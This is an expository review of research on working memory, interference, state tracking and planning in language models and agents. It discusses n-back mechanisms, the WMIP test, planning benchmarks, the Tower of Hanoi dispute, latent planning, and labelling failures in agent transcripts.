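A test can be much harder for a model when the input contains several plausible answers. In proactive interference, earlier information gets in the way of recalling newer information. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tested for this by giving models a stream of updates. In a small example, the value of "visual art" changes from Braque to Pollock to Basquiat to seascape, mixed in with updates to "tools" and "landform". The model then has to report the latest value in each category. The actual test had 46 categories, each with 3 to 400 values.

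Accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. Larger models declined more slowly, but a longer context window made no significant difference. With few updates, most wrong answers were values that came shortly before the correct one. As updates accumulated, models returned much older values, and eventually values that had never appeared.

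To separate interference from length, Wang and Sun kept the stream the same size and varied how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to report 2 categories, but its accuracy fell below 5 per cent when it had to report 46. Stream length alone can't explain this drop. However, the comparison doesn't isolate interference completely, because reporting 46 values also takes a longer answer and more searches.

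Telling the models to forget a category's earlier values raised accuracy by less than ten percentage points at 100 updates, and errors then clustered around the values just before the instruction. Adding a fake exchange in which the model appeared to have already answered a question about the earlier values helped more. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45. All of these models date from before May 2025. Versions that reasoned at length did no better than the ordinary versions in three of four comparisons.

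These errors complicate the diagnosis of the bookkeeping agent that paid $4,200 instead of $3,600. It may have paid the old balance because it hadn't reread the ledger, as first appeared, or it may have returned the old value even though the new one was in its text. Having the credit tool report the new balance is therefore a better test than looking at the wrong amounts. If interference is the cause, the errors that remain after that change should be most common for suppliers whose balances have changed many times.

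Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *Transformers Remember First, Forget Last*, tested 39 models and found that earlier items disrupted memory for later ones more than the reverse. In people, the reverse effect is usually stronger. They argue from several findings that these two kinds of interference have separate mechanisms.

Irrelevant text can also have much the same effect as extra work. Baddeley and Hitch had people do two tasks at once. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (Emura and Sugawara, 2026) did the same with seven models by scattering sums among the words of a sentence. Some sentences were absurd, such as one in which a cocktail blends a bartender. People under mental load tend to read this as the bartender blending the cocktail. GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini made this kind of mistake more when they had to solve the sums than when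 they could ignore them, although o3-mini and o4-mini still answered nearly everything correctly. The other four models generally did no worse when they had to solve the sums, so the irrelevant text alone was enough to impair their comprehension.

### Finding the letter and misreading it

Experiments inside the network can show whether a model attended to the wrong positions or misused the information it retrieved. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) compares two explanations of n-back errors. According to the precision account, the model can't focus its attention sharply enough. Suppose the target, the letter needed for the answer, has an attention score of 5, the letters on either side have 4, and 20 other positions have 0. Attention weights are proportional to *e* raised to the score, so the target gets 53 per cent of the weight and its two neighbours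 get 39 per cent between them, which means much of the retrieved information comes from the wrong letters.

According to the interference account, attention reaches the target letter, but the model mixes in information about other recent letters, which corrupts its decision. *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, Ji-An et al., 2026) had already reported support for this account. As Gong describes the results, errors leaned towards recent letters, and the model's internal representations of different letters overlapped. But blurred attention would also produce errors that lean towards neighbouring letters, so the two accounts still needed a direct comparison.

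Gong tested 15 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with between 70 million and 14 billion parameters. All are small or old by current standards. Each prompt included three solved sequences and showed the correct answers to earlier letters, which kept the models from copying their own mistakes. The measure of performance was sensitivity, or *d*′, which separates the ability to recognise matches from a general readiness to report them:

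*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. A model that reports 81 per cent of real matches and wrongly reports 23 per cent of non-matches has a *d*′ of 0.88 + 0.74 = 1.62. Guessing gives a *d*′ of 0. The models' median *d*′ fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back. At 2-back, they wrongly reported matches for 79 per cent of lures one place away from the target, but for only 4 per cent of other non-matches.

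To find the most important attention heads, Gong ran each model on two sequences that differed only in the target letter, so that "match" was the correct answer for only one of them. Gong then copied one head's output at a time from one run to the other and measured how far this shifted the answer. Next, Gong checked where the five most important heads attended when a model missed a real match. The precision account predicts that their attention should be off target on these trials, but in the typical model it was off target on only 16 per cent of misses at 2-back and 7 per cent at 3-back. On many of the other misses, the heads' output already favoured the wrong answer. On others, it favoured the right answer, but later layers did not preserve it.

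When a model mistook a lure for a match, its heads nearly always gave the lure more attention than the target. This alone favours neither account, because heads that search for a repeat of the current letter will find it at the lure. To avoid the error, the model needs information that the repeat is in the wrong place. Gong tested for this information with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to tell matches from lures using the model's internal activity. The information was present, but the model made little use of it. Given a random match and a random lure at 2-back, the typical probe almost always ranked the match higher, while the model's own preference did so only 63 per cent of the time. The probe also correctly identified 95 per cent of the lures that the model had mistaken for matches.

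A probe can find information that doesn't affect a model's decisions, so Gong also changed the models' internal activity. The table gives the median change in *d*′ across 43 combinations of model and *n* (2-back to 4-back).

| Change | Effect on *d*′ |
|---|---|
| Replacing the output of the ten most important heads with its average | −0.93 |
| Doing the same to ten random heads | 0.00 |
| Sharpening the attention of the top three heads | +0.05 |
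| Removing half of the information about which letter each non-target is | +0.60 |
| Doing the same with randomly chosen information | −0.03 |

In the example with scores of 5 and 4, the sharpening would raise the target's share of attention from 53 to 68 per cent. The actual effects of sharpening on *d*′ ranged from −0.30 to +0.30. Removing information about the other letters helped in 42 of the 43 cases. At 2-back and 3-back, this removal typically reduced the false-alarm rate from 23 to 9 per cent and hardly changed the hit rate.

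The gain of 0.60 is weaker evidence for the interference account than it looks. The intervention leaves only the target intact, so the experimenter in effect marks the right letter for the model. It would also reduce errors caused by attention landing on a lure, because it blurs the lure's letter. Gong presents it as a causal test, not a practical repair, since it requires knowing the target beforehand. The failure of sharpening is also ambiguous for lures, because sharpening a head that already favours the lure won't move it to the target. The evidence from missed matches and the probes separates the two accounts better.

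Even that evidence is less clear for the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B. Its top five heads were off target on 68 per cent of misses at 2-back and 51 per cent at 3-back, which by itself fits the precision account. But larger models spread the task over more heads, so attention in the top five may be a weaker guide to attention across the whole model. Removing information about other letters still raised this model's *d*′ at 3-back from 1.60 to 3.38. Gong warns that the findings about particular heads may not apply to models with more than 14 billion parameters.

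The architecture doesn't make this limit inevitable. Gong trained small networks with the same basic design, called a transformer, only on n-back. Performance fell as *n* rose in networks with one attention layer, but with two layers and a suitable way of encoding position, *d*′ stayed at 4.5 or above for every *n* from 1 to 6. At least on n-back, then, a very small transformer can learn to resist interference, although Wang and Sun suggested that weak resistance to it is inherent in transformers.

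### Keeping a running score

Keeping a supplier's balance requires a model to combine changes, which n-back doesn't require. *WMIP* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of state tracking with short problems about points. In one, Leo starts with 15 points, James with 18 and Carol with 15. Carol gives Leo 2 points, then Leo loses 2 and then another 3. The model has to give Leo's final score, which is 15 + 2 − 2 − 3 = 12. James's and Carol's scores don't affect the answer.

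The main test had 60 such problems with three, five or seven changes each. The models were told to give only the final number and had a limit of 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), which left little room for intermediate steps. The 18 models ranged from one with 350 million parameters to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. None used a reasoning mode, and newer models have since replaced the strongest of them. Together they answered 84.9 per cent of single-step arithmetic problems correctly, but 31.7 per cent of the main problems. On longer versions with 50 or more changes, no model scored above 10 per cent.

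Errors in arithmetic can't account for the whole drop. If a model got each step right 85 per cent of the time and made no other errors, it would get a two-step sum right about 72 per cent of the time. But when the score in question changed twice, the models were right only 32 per cent of the time. When it changed once, which required a single step of arithmetic, they were right only 52 per cent of the time. Either the models had trouble picking out the relevant change from the others, or they didn't answer in the required form.

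Hou and colleagues separated these possibilities in part by changing the response protocol for the same 60 problems.

| Instruction | Output limit | Number scored | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give only the final number | 16 tokens | The only number in the reply | 31.7% |
| Give only the final number | 16 tokens | The last number | 32.9% |
| Give only the final number | 512 tokens | The only number in the reply | 31.7% |
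| Give only the final number | 512 tokens | The last number | 50.9% |
| Write steps, with the answer on the last line | 512 tokens | The only number in the reply | 0.2% |
| Write steps, with the answer on the last line | 512 tokens | The last number | 88.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 out of 60 in the first row because it started to show its working and reached the 16-token limit before answering every time. With the same instruction, a 512-token limit and its last number counted as the answer, it scored 60 out of 60, so the zero was not due to how many changes it could track. On 30 other problems with the 16-token limit, making the wording more casual raised its score from 0 to 27.

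The larger limit made no difference to Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 39 both times because it usually gave a single number as instructed. When the instructions asked for written steps, it scored 60. Writing down each new score turns a long problem into a series of short ones, because the model can read the previous result instead of working it out again. Twelve of the 18 models got every problem right this way, including one with only 4 billion parameters that had scored 1 out of 60 on the main test.

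The test therefore measures how well a model does with a particular method, not a fixed capacity such as "five changes". Claude Haiku 4.5 used a different method each time, so its scores of 39 and 60 can both be correct. Newell's rule against averaging over methods applies here, and anyone quoting a score needs to give its protocol too. An agent can usually write as it works, so the score with written steps is probably a better guide to its bookkeeping. The score without them may still matter if the agent goes straight from reading a credit note to making a payment.

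### State tracking and tool use

If the WMIP test measures something agents need, models that do well on it should also be better at using tools. Hou and colleagues used Kendall's τ to compare their results with the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public ranking of how well models call software tools. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings put every pair of models in the same order, 0 when they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on, and −1 when they put every pair in the opposite order.

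The main test's τ with the overall leaderboard score was .449, with a 95 per cent interval from .042 to .836. Ignoring ties, the two rankings put about 72 per cent of pairs of models in the same order. For single-step arithmetic, τ was .716, which corresponds to about 86 per cent of pairs. The difference between the two correlations was −.267, with an interval from −.661 to .094, so the data don't establish that arithmetic is the better predictor.

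They do leave the test without discriminant evidence. By Campbell and Fiske's reasoning, if a state-tracking test measures something that tool use specifically requires, its scores should correlate with the leaderboard more strongly than scores on plain arithmetic do. A positive correlation alone could arise because better models tend to do better at nearly everything.

Problems with the response format complicate the comparison. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, ran out of room in their responses on most of the main problems. Without those models, the state-tracking test did slightly better than arithmetic, by .096, but the interval for that difference also included zero. When models could write out their steps, the correlation with the leaderboard was .633. Hou and colleagues consider the test more useful for finding where a model's answers deteriorate than for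 replacing tests of tool use.

### One capacity or several?

These experiments involve at least four operations that people might call working memory. A model has to locate the relevant item, read it out without interference from similar items, combine it with later changes and, if the protocol allows, write down the result. Gong's evidence separates locating an item from reading it out, since attention can reach the right letter while the answer is still wrong. The WMIP protocols separate writing down the result from the other three operations.

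Another comparison by Hou and colleagues separates reading from updating. In one version of the problems, the scores that models were asked about changed. In the other, only other people's scores changed. Llama 3.3 70B got 53 out of 60 right when the scores it was asked about stayed the same, but only 4 out of 60 when they changed. GPT-5.2 got every problem right in both versions. This is a single dissociation, so reading and updating may rely on the same ability, with updating being the harder task. Many models also ran out of room on these problems, which makes comparisons across all 18 models less reliable.

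The models may not be "updating" at all. Hou and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zilu Tang and colleagues that used problems about objects moving between boxes. Probes and interventions on three open models indicated that they gathered the relevant information when they reached the question, rather than revising the contents of a box after each move. A model that worked this way on the points problems would not keep a running score for Leo. It would have to find all his changes at the end and combine them at once, which could explain why errors grow with the number of relevant changes even though the model has forgotten nothing.

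For overwritten values, the same strategy requires finding the latest value and ignoring the others, with nothing to add up. A model could be good at one task and bad at the other without having a better or worse memory in general. But interference between similar items could affect both tasks, giving them at least one shared source of error.

Nobody has yet settled whether these tests depend on a single working memory by changing one internal process in a set of models and giving them all of the tests. If reducing interference from irrelevant items improved performance on n-back but not on tracking overwritten values or keeping a running score, it would be misleading to call all three "working memory" tasks.

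The distinction already matters for repairs. If the bookkeeping agent confuses an old balance with a new one, removing the old one from its text may help. If it finds the balance and the credit note but combines them wrongly, the ledger tool can do the subtraction. If it has to recombine the same changes before every payment, telling it to write down the new balance after each credit may be enough.

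## Is planning a single ability?

Researchers use "planning" as loosely as they use "working memory". For the bookkeeping agent, it could mean listing steps that settle every invoice, judging whether an invoice can ever be paid under the approval rules, choosing which tool to call next, or representing a later word of a sentence before writing it. Listing the steps is closest to what psychologists mean by planning. The other three might not depend on the same ability, so a result about one of them is weak evidence about planning in general until someone shows that they are correlated.

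In work on agents, planning often means deciding what to look for and with which tools. In *DeepPlanner*, Fan, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write a research plan before searching the web. In ordinary training, the model was much less certain of its next token while planning than while doing other things, and they took this as a sign of underdeveloped planning. But the model may have been less certain because a question can have many good research plans, while a search request has only one correct format. Their training method gave extra weight to uncertain tokens and to efficient solutions to harder questions, and it raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 64.4 to 67.1 per cent. Those scores are for final answers, so the gain could come from better plans, better searches or better use of the results.

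### Producing a valid plan

Symbolic planning problems offer a stricter test. A formal description lists the objects, the starting situation, the goal and the available actions, along with the conditions each action requires and the changes it makes. For example, a truck can drive only between connected cities, and driving changes its location. Software can check whether a plan is valid, meaning that each action is possible when it is taken and the goal is met at the end.

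In 2023, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues introduced PlanBench, which presents such problems in English. One of its tests, Mystery Blocksworld, keeps the rules of a block-stacking problem but renames the objects and relations, as *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) explains. Renaming makes no difference to a system that works from the rules, but it removes the cues that a system needs if it relies on what it has read about stacking blocks. Early models failed almost completely on the renamed problems. In 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models can't plan by themselves but can help by proposing plans for an external program to check.

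Leading models have since become much better at this. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems in eight domains and gave each model one attempt at each, without tools. Their block problems had up to 477 blocks, while PlanBench's have at most 5. The table shows how many problems each system solved with ordinary names and with random strings instead of those names. Renaming doesn't affect Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

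| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

These results refute the general claim that language models can't plan on their own. Kambhampati's advice to check the plans still makes sense, because Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 problems. The language models used far more computing power than the conventional programs, and the test accepted any valid plan, not just the shortest. Newer models have since replaced all the language models in the table.

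The domain scores suggest that even producing valid plans isn't a single ability. With random names, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 solved similar numbers of problems overall. But Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 25 of the 45 block-stacking problems to GPT-5's 12, while GPT-5 solved 28 of the 45 problems about running a lift to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 10. The differences were in the same directions with ordinary names. A double dissociation this large is unlikely to be due to chance, so a single planning score cannot describe both models.

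The cause may be familiarity with particular problems. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it often recognised the block-stacking problems behind the random names, but never the lift problems. If Gemini 2.5 Pro did the same, it could have used a remembered strategy for blocks. But recognition made little visible difference to how much renaming lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score. After renaming, it solved seven fewer problems in the four domains it recognised and seven fewer in the four it did not.

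### Eight kinds of planning question

A count of valid plans doesn't show why a model fails. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for separate abilities using ACPBench-Hard, a benchmark with eight kinds of planning question and 130 examples of each. They tested Qwen, Gemma and Granite models with at most 27 billion parameters. The models answered directly, after written reasoning, or as agents that used files to keep notes on their search.

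Huang and colleagues fitted item response models with one to four abilities to the right and wrong answers. They chose a noncompensatory model with two abilities, in which the chance of a right answer is the product of the chances of success on each ability. One ability, which they called operational reasoning, concerns single actions and their immediate effects. The other, structural enumeration, concerns what can or must happen across all the situations that could arise. The table shows which ability's demands mainly made each kind of question hard.

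| What the model has to do | Main source of difficulty |
|---|---|
| List every action that is possible now | Operational reasoning, with some structural enumeration |
| State what an action changes | Operational reasoning |
| Find the first step at which a plan fails | Operational reasoning |
| Choose a next action that leads to the goal | Neither stands out |
| Remove unnecessary steps from a plan | Neither; these were the easiest questions |
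| Judge which facts can ever become true (reachability) | Structural enumeration |
| Name an action that can never become possible | Structural enumeration |
| Name a fact that every successful plan must make true on the way (a landmark) | Structural enumeration |

Larger models had much higher estimated operational reasoning, with a coefficient of 4.34 on the logarithm of model size. The coefficient for structural enumeration was 0.07. Written reasoning raised estimated operational reasoning and slightly lowered estimated structural enumeration. Huang and colleagues concluded that neither larger models nor longer reasoning will improve structural enumeration much.

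That conclusion is about an inferred ability, and the actual scores show a different pattern. With written reasoning, average accuracy was about 29 per cent on both reachability and landmarks. Qwen3.5-27B, one of the largest models, scored 57 per cent on reachability and 54 per cent on landmarks. In the two-ability model, operational reasoning can account for such gains, because every question requires some of both abilities. Someone choosing an agent for a job that involves dead ends could therefore benefit from a larger model.

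### Does the evidence support exactly two abilities?

A model with more abilities can fit the existing answers more closely even if the extra abilities mean nothing. Huang and colleagues therefore used two measures that penalise extra parameters. For a model with *k* parameters that gives the observed answers a probability of *L*,

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*

where *n* is the sample size. Lower values are better. They also hid a fifth of the answers at a time and measured how well each model predicted them.

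| Model | AIC | BIC | Error on hidden answers | Hidden answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ability | 21,245 | 21,460 | .357 | 84.7% |
| Two, adding | 23,033 | 23,462 | .353 | 84.7% |
| Two, multiplying | 20,978 | 21,408 | .325 | 86.1% |
| Three, multiplying | 22,824 | 23,468 | .321 | 86.2% |
| Four, multiplying | 24,773 | 25,632 | .319 | 86.3% |

The statistical model with two multiplying abilities has the lowest AIC and BIC, but the BIC result depends on how one counts the sample. The published values imply that *n* is 9, the number of language models in this analysis. Each language model answered under three conditions, giving 27 sets of answers. If *n* is 27, the BIC favours one ability, with a value of about 22,656 compared with 23,801 for two.

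The AIC doesn't depend on *n* and still favours two abilities. But it treats all parameters as free to take any value, while the fitting method discouraged large values for most of them, so its penalty on the models with three and four abilities is probably too heavy. The model with four abilities predicted the hidden answers best, though most of the improvement came from adding the second ability.

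The comparison also provides little evidence that abilities multiply instead of adding up. The additive model that Huang and colleagues describe weights the abilities equally on every question, so only their sum affects the chance of success. That sum is a single number, so the one-ability model can express every pattern that this model can. A fairer additive model would let each question depend more on one ability than on the other.

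A single ability might even be enough if each question also had its own upper limit on the chance of success. Estimated structural enumeration hardly varied with model size, so its part of the product may work much like such a limit. Huang and colleagues didn't test a model of this kind. So the results are good evidence that one ability and one difficulty per question are not enough, but weaker evidence for two abilities in particular.

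Having only nine models, all related, adds to the uncertainty. The hidden answers came from the same models and questions as the rest, so predicting them doesn't show that the two abilities would apply to new models or questions.

### Finding an answer or checking one

The results also depend on the answer format. Huang and colleagues compared written answers with yes-or-no versions of the same kinds of question. Accuracy rose most in the yes-or-no format for questions that demanded a lot of structural enumeration, which they took as a sign that models have trouble finding candidates for themselves. But guessing alone gets half of yes-or-no questions right, so the last column of the table corrects for this by subtracting 50 percentage points from the yes-or-no score and doubling the result. The rows are ordered from lowest to highest demand for structural enumeration.

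| Question | Written answer | Yes or no | Yes or no, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First failing step | 46% | 71% | 43% |
| Effects of an action | 46% | 85% | 71% |
| Reachability | 29% | 75% | 50% |
| Landmarks | 25% | 77% | 54% |
| Possible actions | 16% | 82% | 63% |
| Impossible actions | 3% | 63% | 25% |

The rank correlation between structural difficulty and the gain from yes-or-no answers is .94 before the correction and .54 after it. With six kinds of question, a correlation of .54 could easily be chance. Models still gained a lot on several of them. On questions about possible actions, some of the gain may come from the scoring, since a written list must include every possible action, while a yes-or-no question is about only one.

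A more direct experiment gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete list of the facts that can become true, so the model had less searching to do. Its reachability score rose from 57 to 70 per cent. Irrelevant text of the same length had no such effect, and false lists lowered accuracy. The complete list raised estimated structural enumeration without clearly changing operational reasoning, which is better evidence for the distinction between the two than the comparison of fit.

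The list helped much less on the other two kinds of question that need structural enumeration. The landmark score fell from 54 to 52 per cent, which is unsurprising because knowing which facts can become true doesn't show which are unavoidable. For impossible actions, the score rose only from 7 to 10 per cent even though the model received the actions that can become possible, so finding those actions is probably not the only obstacle.

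One recorded failure suggests that planning depends on identifying the facts of a problem correctly, as well as on searching through possible actions. A model had to name an action that could never become possible in a delivery problem. Unloading the aeroplane at a place without an airport would have been correct, but the model named a flight between two airports, which was possible immediately. The problem listed the airports, but the model had inferred them from where the aeroplane started. Even a complete search based on that mistake would give the wrong answer.

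Huang and colleagues left out the leading proprietary models and acknowledge that different abilities may emerge in larger models. Corrêa and colleagues' results don't show whether this happens, because a score for complete plans combines both kinds of question. Giving ACPBench-Hard to models that can produce valid plans of several hundred steps would show whether they still have trouble with reachability and landmarks.

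### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

A dispute about the Tower of Hanoi puzzle centered on whether models had failed at planning or at execution. In the puzzle, the player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time. The player may use a third peg but may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

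In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzles passed a certain size, around eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi. Near this point, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were usually well below their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning tasks.

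One experiment by Shojaee and colleagues is evidence against planning as the cause of the failures. Giving the models the algorithm for solving the puzzle didn't improve their performance. It should have helped if they had failed because they couldn't produce a plan. Perhaps the models could already produce this well-known algorithm, or perhaps they couldn't follow it reliably for that many moves. The researchers found the same result on a less familiar puzzle about swapping coloured checkers, which makes the first explanation less likely.

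The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which Claude Opus largely wrote. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Lawsen later called it a joke and that it contains many mistakes. But it makes several points that can be checked.

The clearest criticism is of River Crossing, a puzzle in which actors and their agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. Shojaee and colleagues included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which are impossible to solve. They later limited their analysis to fewer than six pairs. Most models failed even with three pairs, which need only 11 moves, so the impossible puzzles don't explain the whole result.

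Lawsen also argued that models stopped early because the lists of moves were long. Some models did write that they would stop to keep the answer short. But by Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the moves needed to solve 12 or 13 disks. Shojaee and colleagues add that with eight disks, the first wrong move usually came at around move 40 of 255, and a model that only cut a correct list short would not make a wrong move there.

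Finally, Lawsen asked several models to write a program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Their success shows that they could produce the general method, which is a kind of planning, without carrying out 32,767 moves. It doesn't show that they could have worked out the method themselves, because the program is a standard exercise.

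### Small errors and later reruns

Many small errors could also produce a sudden collapse. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports the same pattern in a version with ten randomly labelled disks, and attributes it to accumulating random errors rather than a failure of reasoning. But a single error rate for all puzzle sizes does not fit the results of Shojaee and colleagues. If the first mistake came at move 40 on average, the chance of a mistake would be about 1 in 40 per move, and a model would solve the five-disk puzzle only 46 per cent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved it, so its error rate per move must have been higher in larger puzzles.

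In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, so that no single answer had to be long. The model still struggled with Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. On River Crossing, it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work. In River Crossing, then, the hard part was finding a valid route, not writing a long one. A low "planning" score can therefore mean different things for the two puzzles.

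Poor state tracking is another possible cause, since the solver has to know where every disk is. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 a tool that made each move and returned the new position. The models failed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote the whole solution at once, and they often looped. Losing track of the disks can't explain this, because the current position was in the text. Making one move at a time may have stopped the models from reciting a memorised solution, in which case the original test overestimated their ability to choose moves. Su and colleagues ran each test only once, so the exact size at which performance collapses is uncertain.

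All of these reruns used models that have since been superseded. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extended the approach to nine puzzles and newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It still describes a sharp collapse in performance on the Tower of Hanoi and attributes it to limited state tracking. But in the study by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps for a lift problem, so a few hundred moves is not a general limit.

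A test can separate these causes only if it records more than whether the puzzle was solved. *LEAD* (2026) supplies the strategy and has the model write both the move and the resulting position at every step, which makes it possible to tell a wrong move from a wrong record of the disks.

### Preparing for a later word

A model may have plans besides the one it writes out, because its internal activity can represent something it has yet to write. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second ending in "starving rabbit". The researchers found internal activity that represented "rabbit" before the model reached that word. Altering this activity changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

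*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines latent planning by two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the words in between so that the later word fits. For example, a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "The capital of Texas". If this representation causes the model to write "Austin" later, but the model would have written "is" next anyway, it meets only the first condition.

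Researchers tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an accountant", the model has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model did this reliably, while the smallest two always chose "a". Internal features that represented the coming noun affected the choice. Switching them off made "an" less likely, and amplifying them corrected many errors in the middle-sized and large models.

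Rhyming showed much less backward planning. The largest of these models rhymed about 60 per cent of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for the rhyme, the model produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, but they suited the new rhyme no better than the original words had. The model usually wrote most of the line without much preparation and retrieved the rhyming sound near the end.

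Other evidence also varies by model. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that altering activity at the line break could change the upcoming rhyme in Gemma 2 9B, but not in Llama 3.1 8B. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found clear information about the rhyme at the line break only in the largest of the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models it tested. That result comes from probes, which can't show whether the models used the information.

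Planning may not be a single ability, since "an accountant" and the couplets involved different mechanisms within the same model. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan separately for each kind of task, starting with the common ones, and end up with "piecemeal planning abilities" instead of one general mechanism. Their evidence comes from one family of small models and a few simple tasks, so larger models could have a more general mechanism.

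The findings are only distantly related to an agent's plans. They show that a model can prepare for a word before writing it, sometimes by adjusting the words in between, but not that it represents a series of actions, predicts what each one will change, or revises the series when a tool returns something unexpected. An agent could still do these things without internal planning, because it can write down a plan and reread it at each step.

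Researchers could test whether the bookkeeping agent plans backward across steps. While the agent is still looking up invoices, they could find the activity that represents the supplier it will eventually pay, and change it to represent a second supplier. If the agent then checked the second supplier's invoices and balance before paying, the representation would have shaped the steps leading to the payment. If it carried on with the original lookups and changed only the name on the payment, the representation would have affected only the final action.

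## How are the components of a particular task found and tested?

Researchers can list the components of one task without a theory of general faculties. They can read failed runs and name what went wrong, ask experts what the job requires, or take the steps from the harness or from an established way of doing the work. There are then four main ways to test the proposed list. Researchers can label failures in transcripts, test each component separately, use a weaker or stronger model for one component, or supply the correct output of one stage. The evidence gets stronger in that order, because only the last two methods change part of a working agent and measure the effect on end-to-end success.

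### Labelling failures in transcripts

In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three annotators read each of 486 failed runs and choose the earliest mistake responsible for the failure. The annotators also chose the phase of work the mistake belonged to (planning, reasoning, action, observation or verification) and what it contradicted, such as the task's instructions or something the agent had already seen. The runs included 400 customer-service jobs for airlines and shops, averaging 29 steps, and 86 programming jobs, averaging 120 steps.

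In one run, a customer wanted to change a booking and perhaps upgrade it for less than $200. At step 25, the agent offered to upgrade only the outbound flight to business class for $152. The upgrade could not go through because the airline's policy required the same class on every flight in a booking. The agent blamed the payment method, tried several others and then passed the customer to a human. The human label and an automatic system that Qi and colleagues built both placed the mistake at step 25, and the system classed it as a planning mistake. But the policy was in the agent's instructions from the start, so someone else might call this a memory failure, or simply say that the agent doesn't check the cabin rule before offering an upgrade.

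The annotators agreed far more on where a run went wrong than on what kind of mistake it was. The table gives their agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

| What the annotators chose | Customer service | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| The decisive step | .91 | .67 |
| The phase of work | .73 | .42 |
| What the mistake contradicted | .41 | .38 |

A decomposition depends on identifying the kind of mistake, and annotators agreed less about that. Even the .67 overstates agreement, because Qi and colleagues started with 110 programming runs and dropped those on which no two annotators chose the same step. The annotators had also seen labels proposed by three language models, which may have made their answers more alike. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports higher agreement, between .78 and .94, for runs by coding agents, but Claude Opus 4.6 drafted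 every label before two people reviewed it.

The categories also depend on who wrote the list. MAST, an earlier taxonomy, has 14 kinds of failure. *AgentRx* (2026) applied its own categories to MAST's 1,022 runs, and 7.6 per cent of the runs received a label with no counterpart in MAST.

Language models are much worse than people at finding the step that annotators chose. The system built by Qi and colleagues found it in an average of 34 per cent of runs across seven collections, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with a simple prompt found it in 31 per cent. On another set of runs, *CatchBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 found it in 45 per cent, and newer models still missed it in about half.

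Higher scores can come from a shortcut. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that, on one set of retail tasks, always naming the last step as the faulty one was right 96 per cent of the time. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes a benchmark whose developers had inserted errors into runs. No step after the faulty one contained reasoning, so choosing the last step that did found the error 99.7 per cent of the time.

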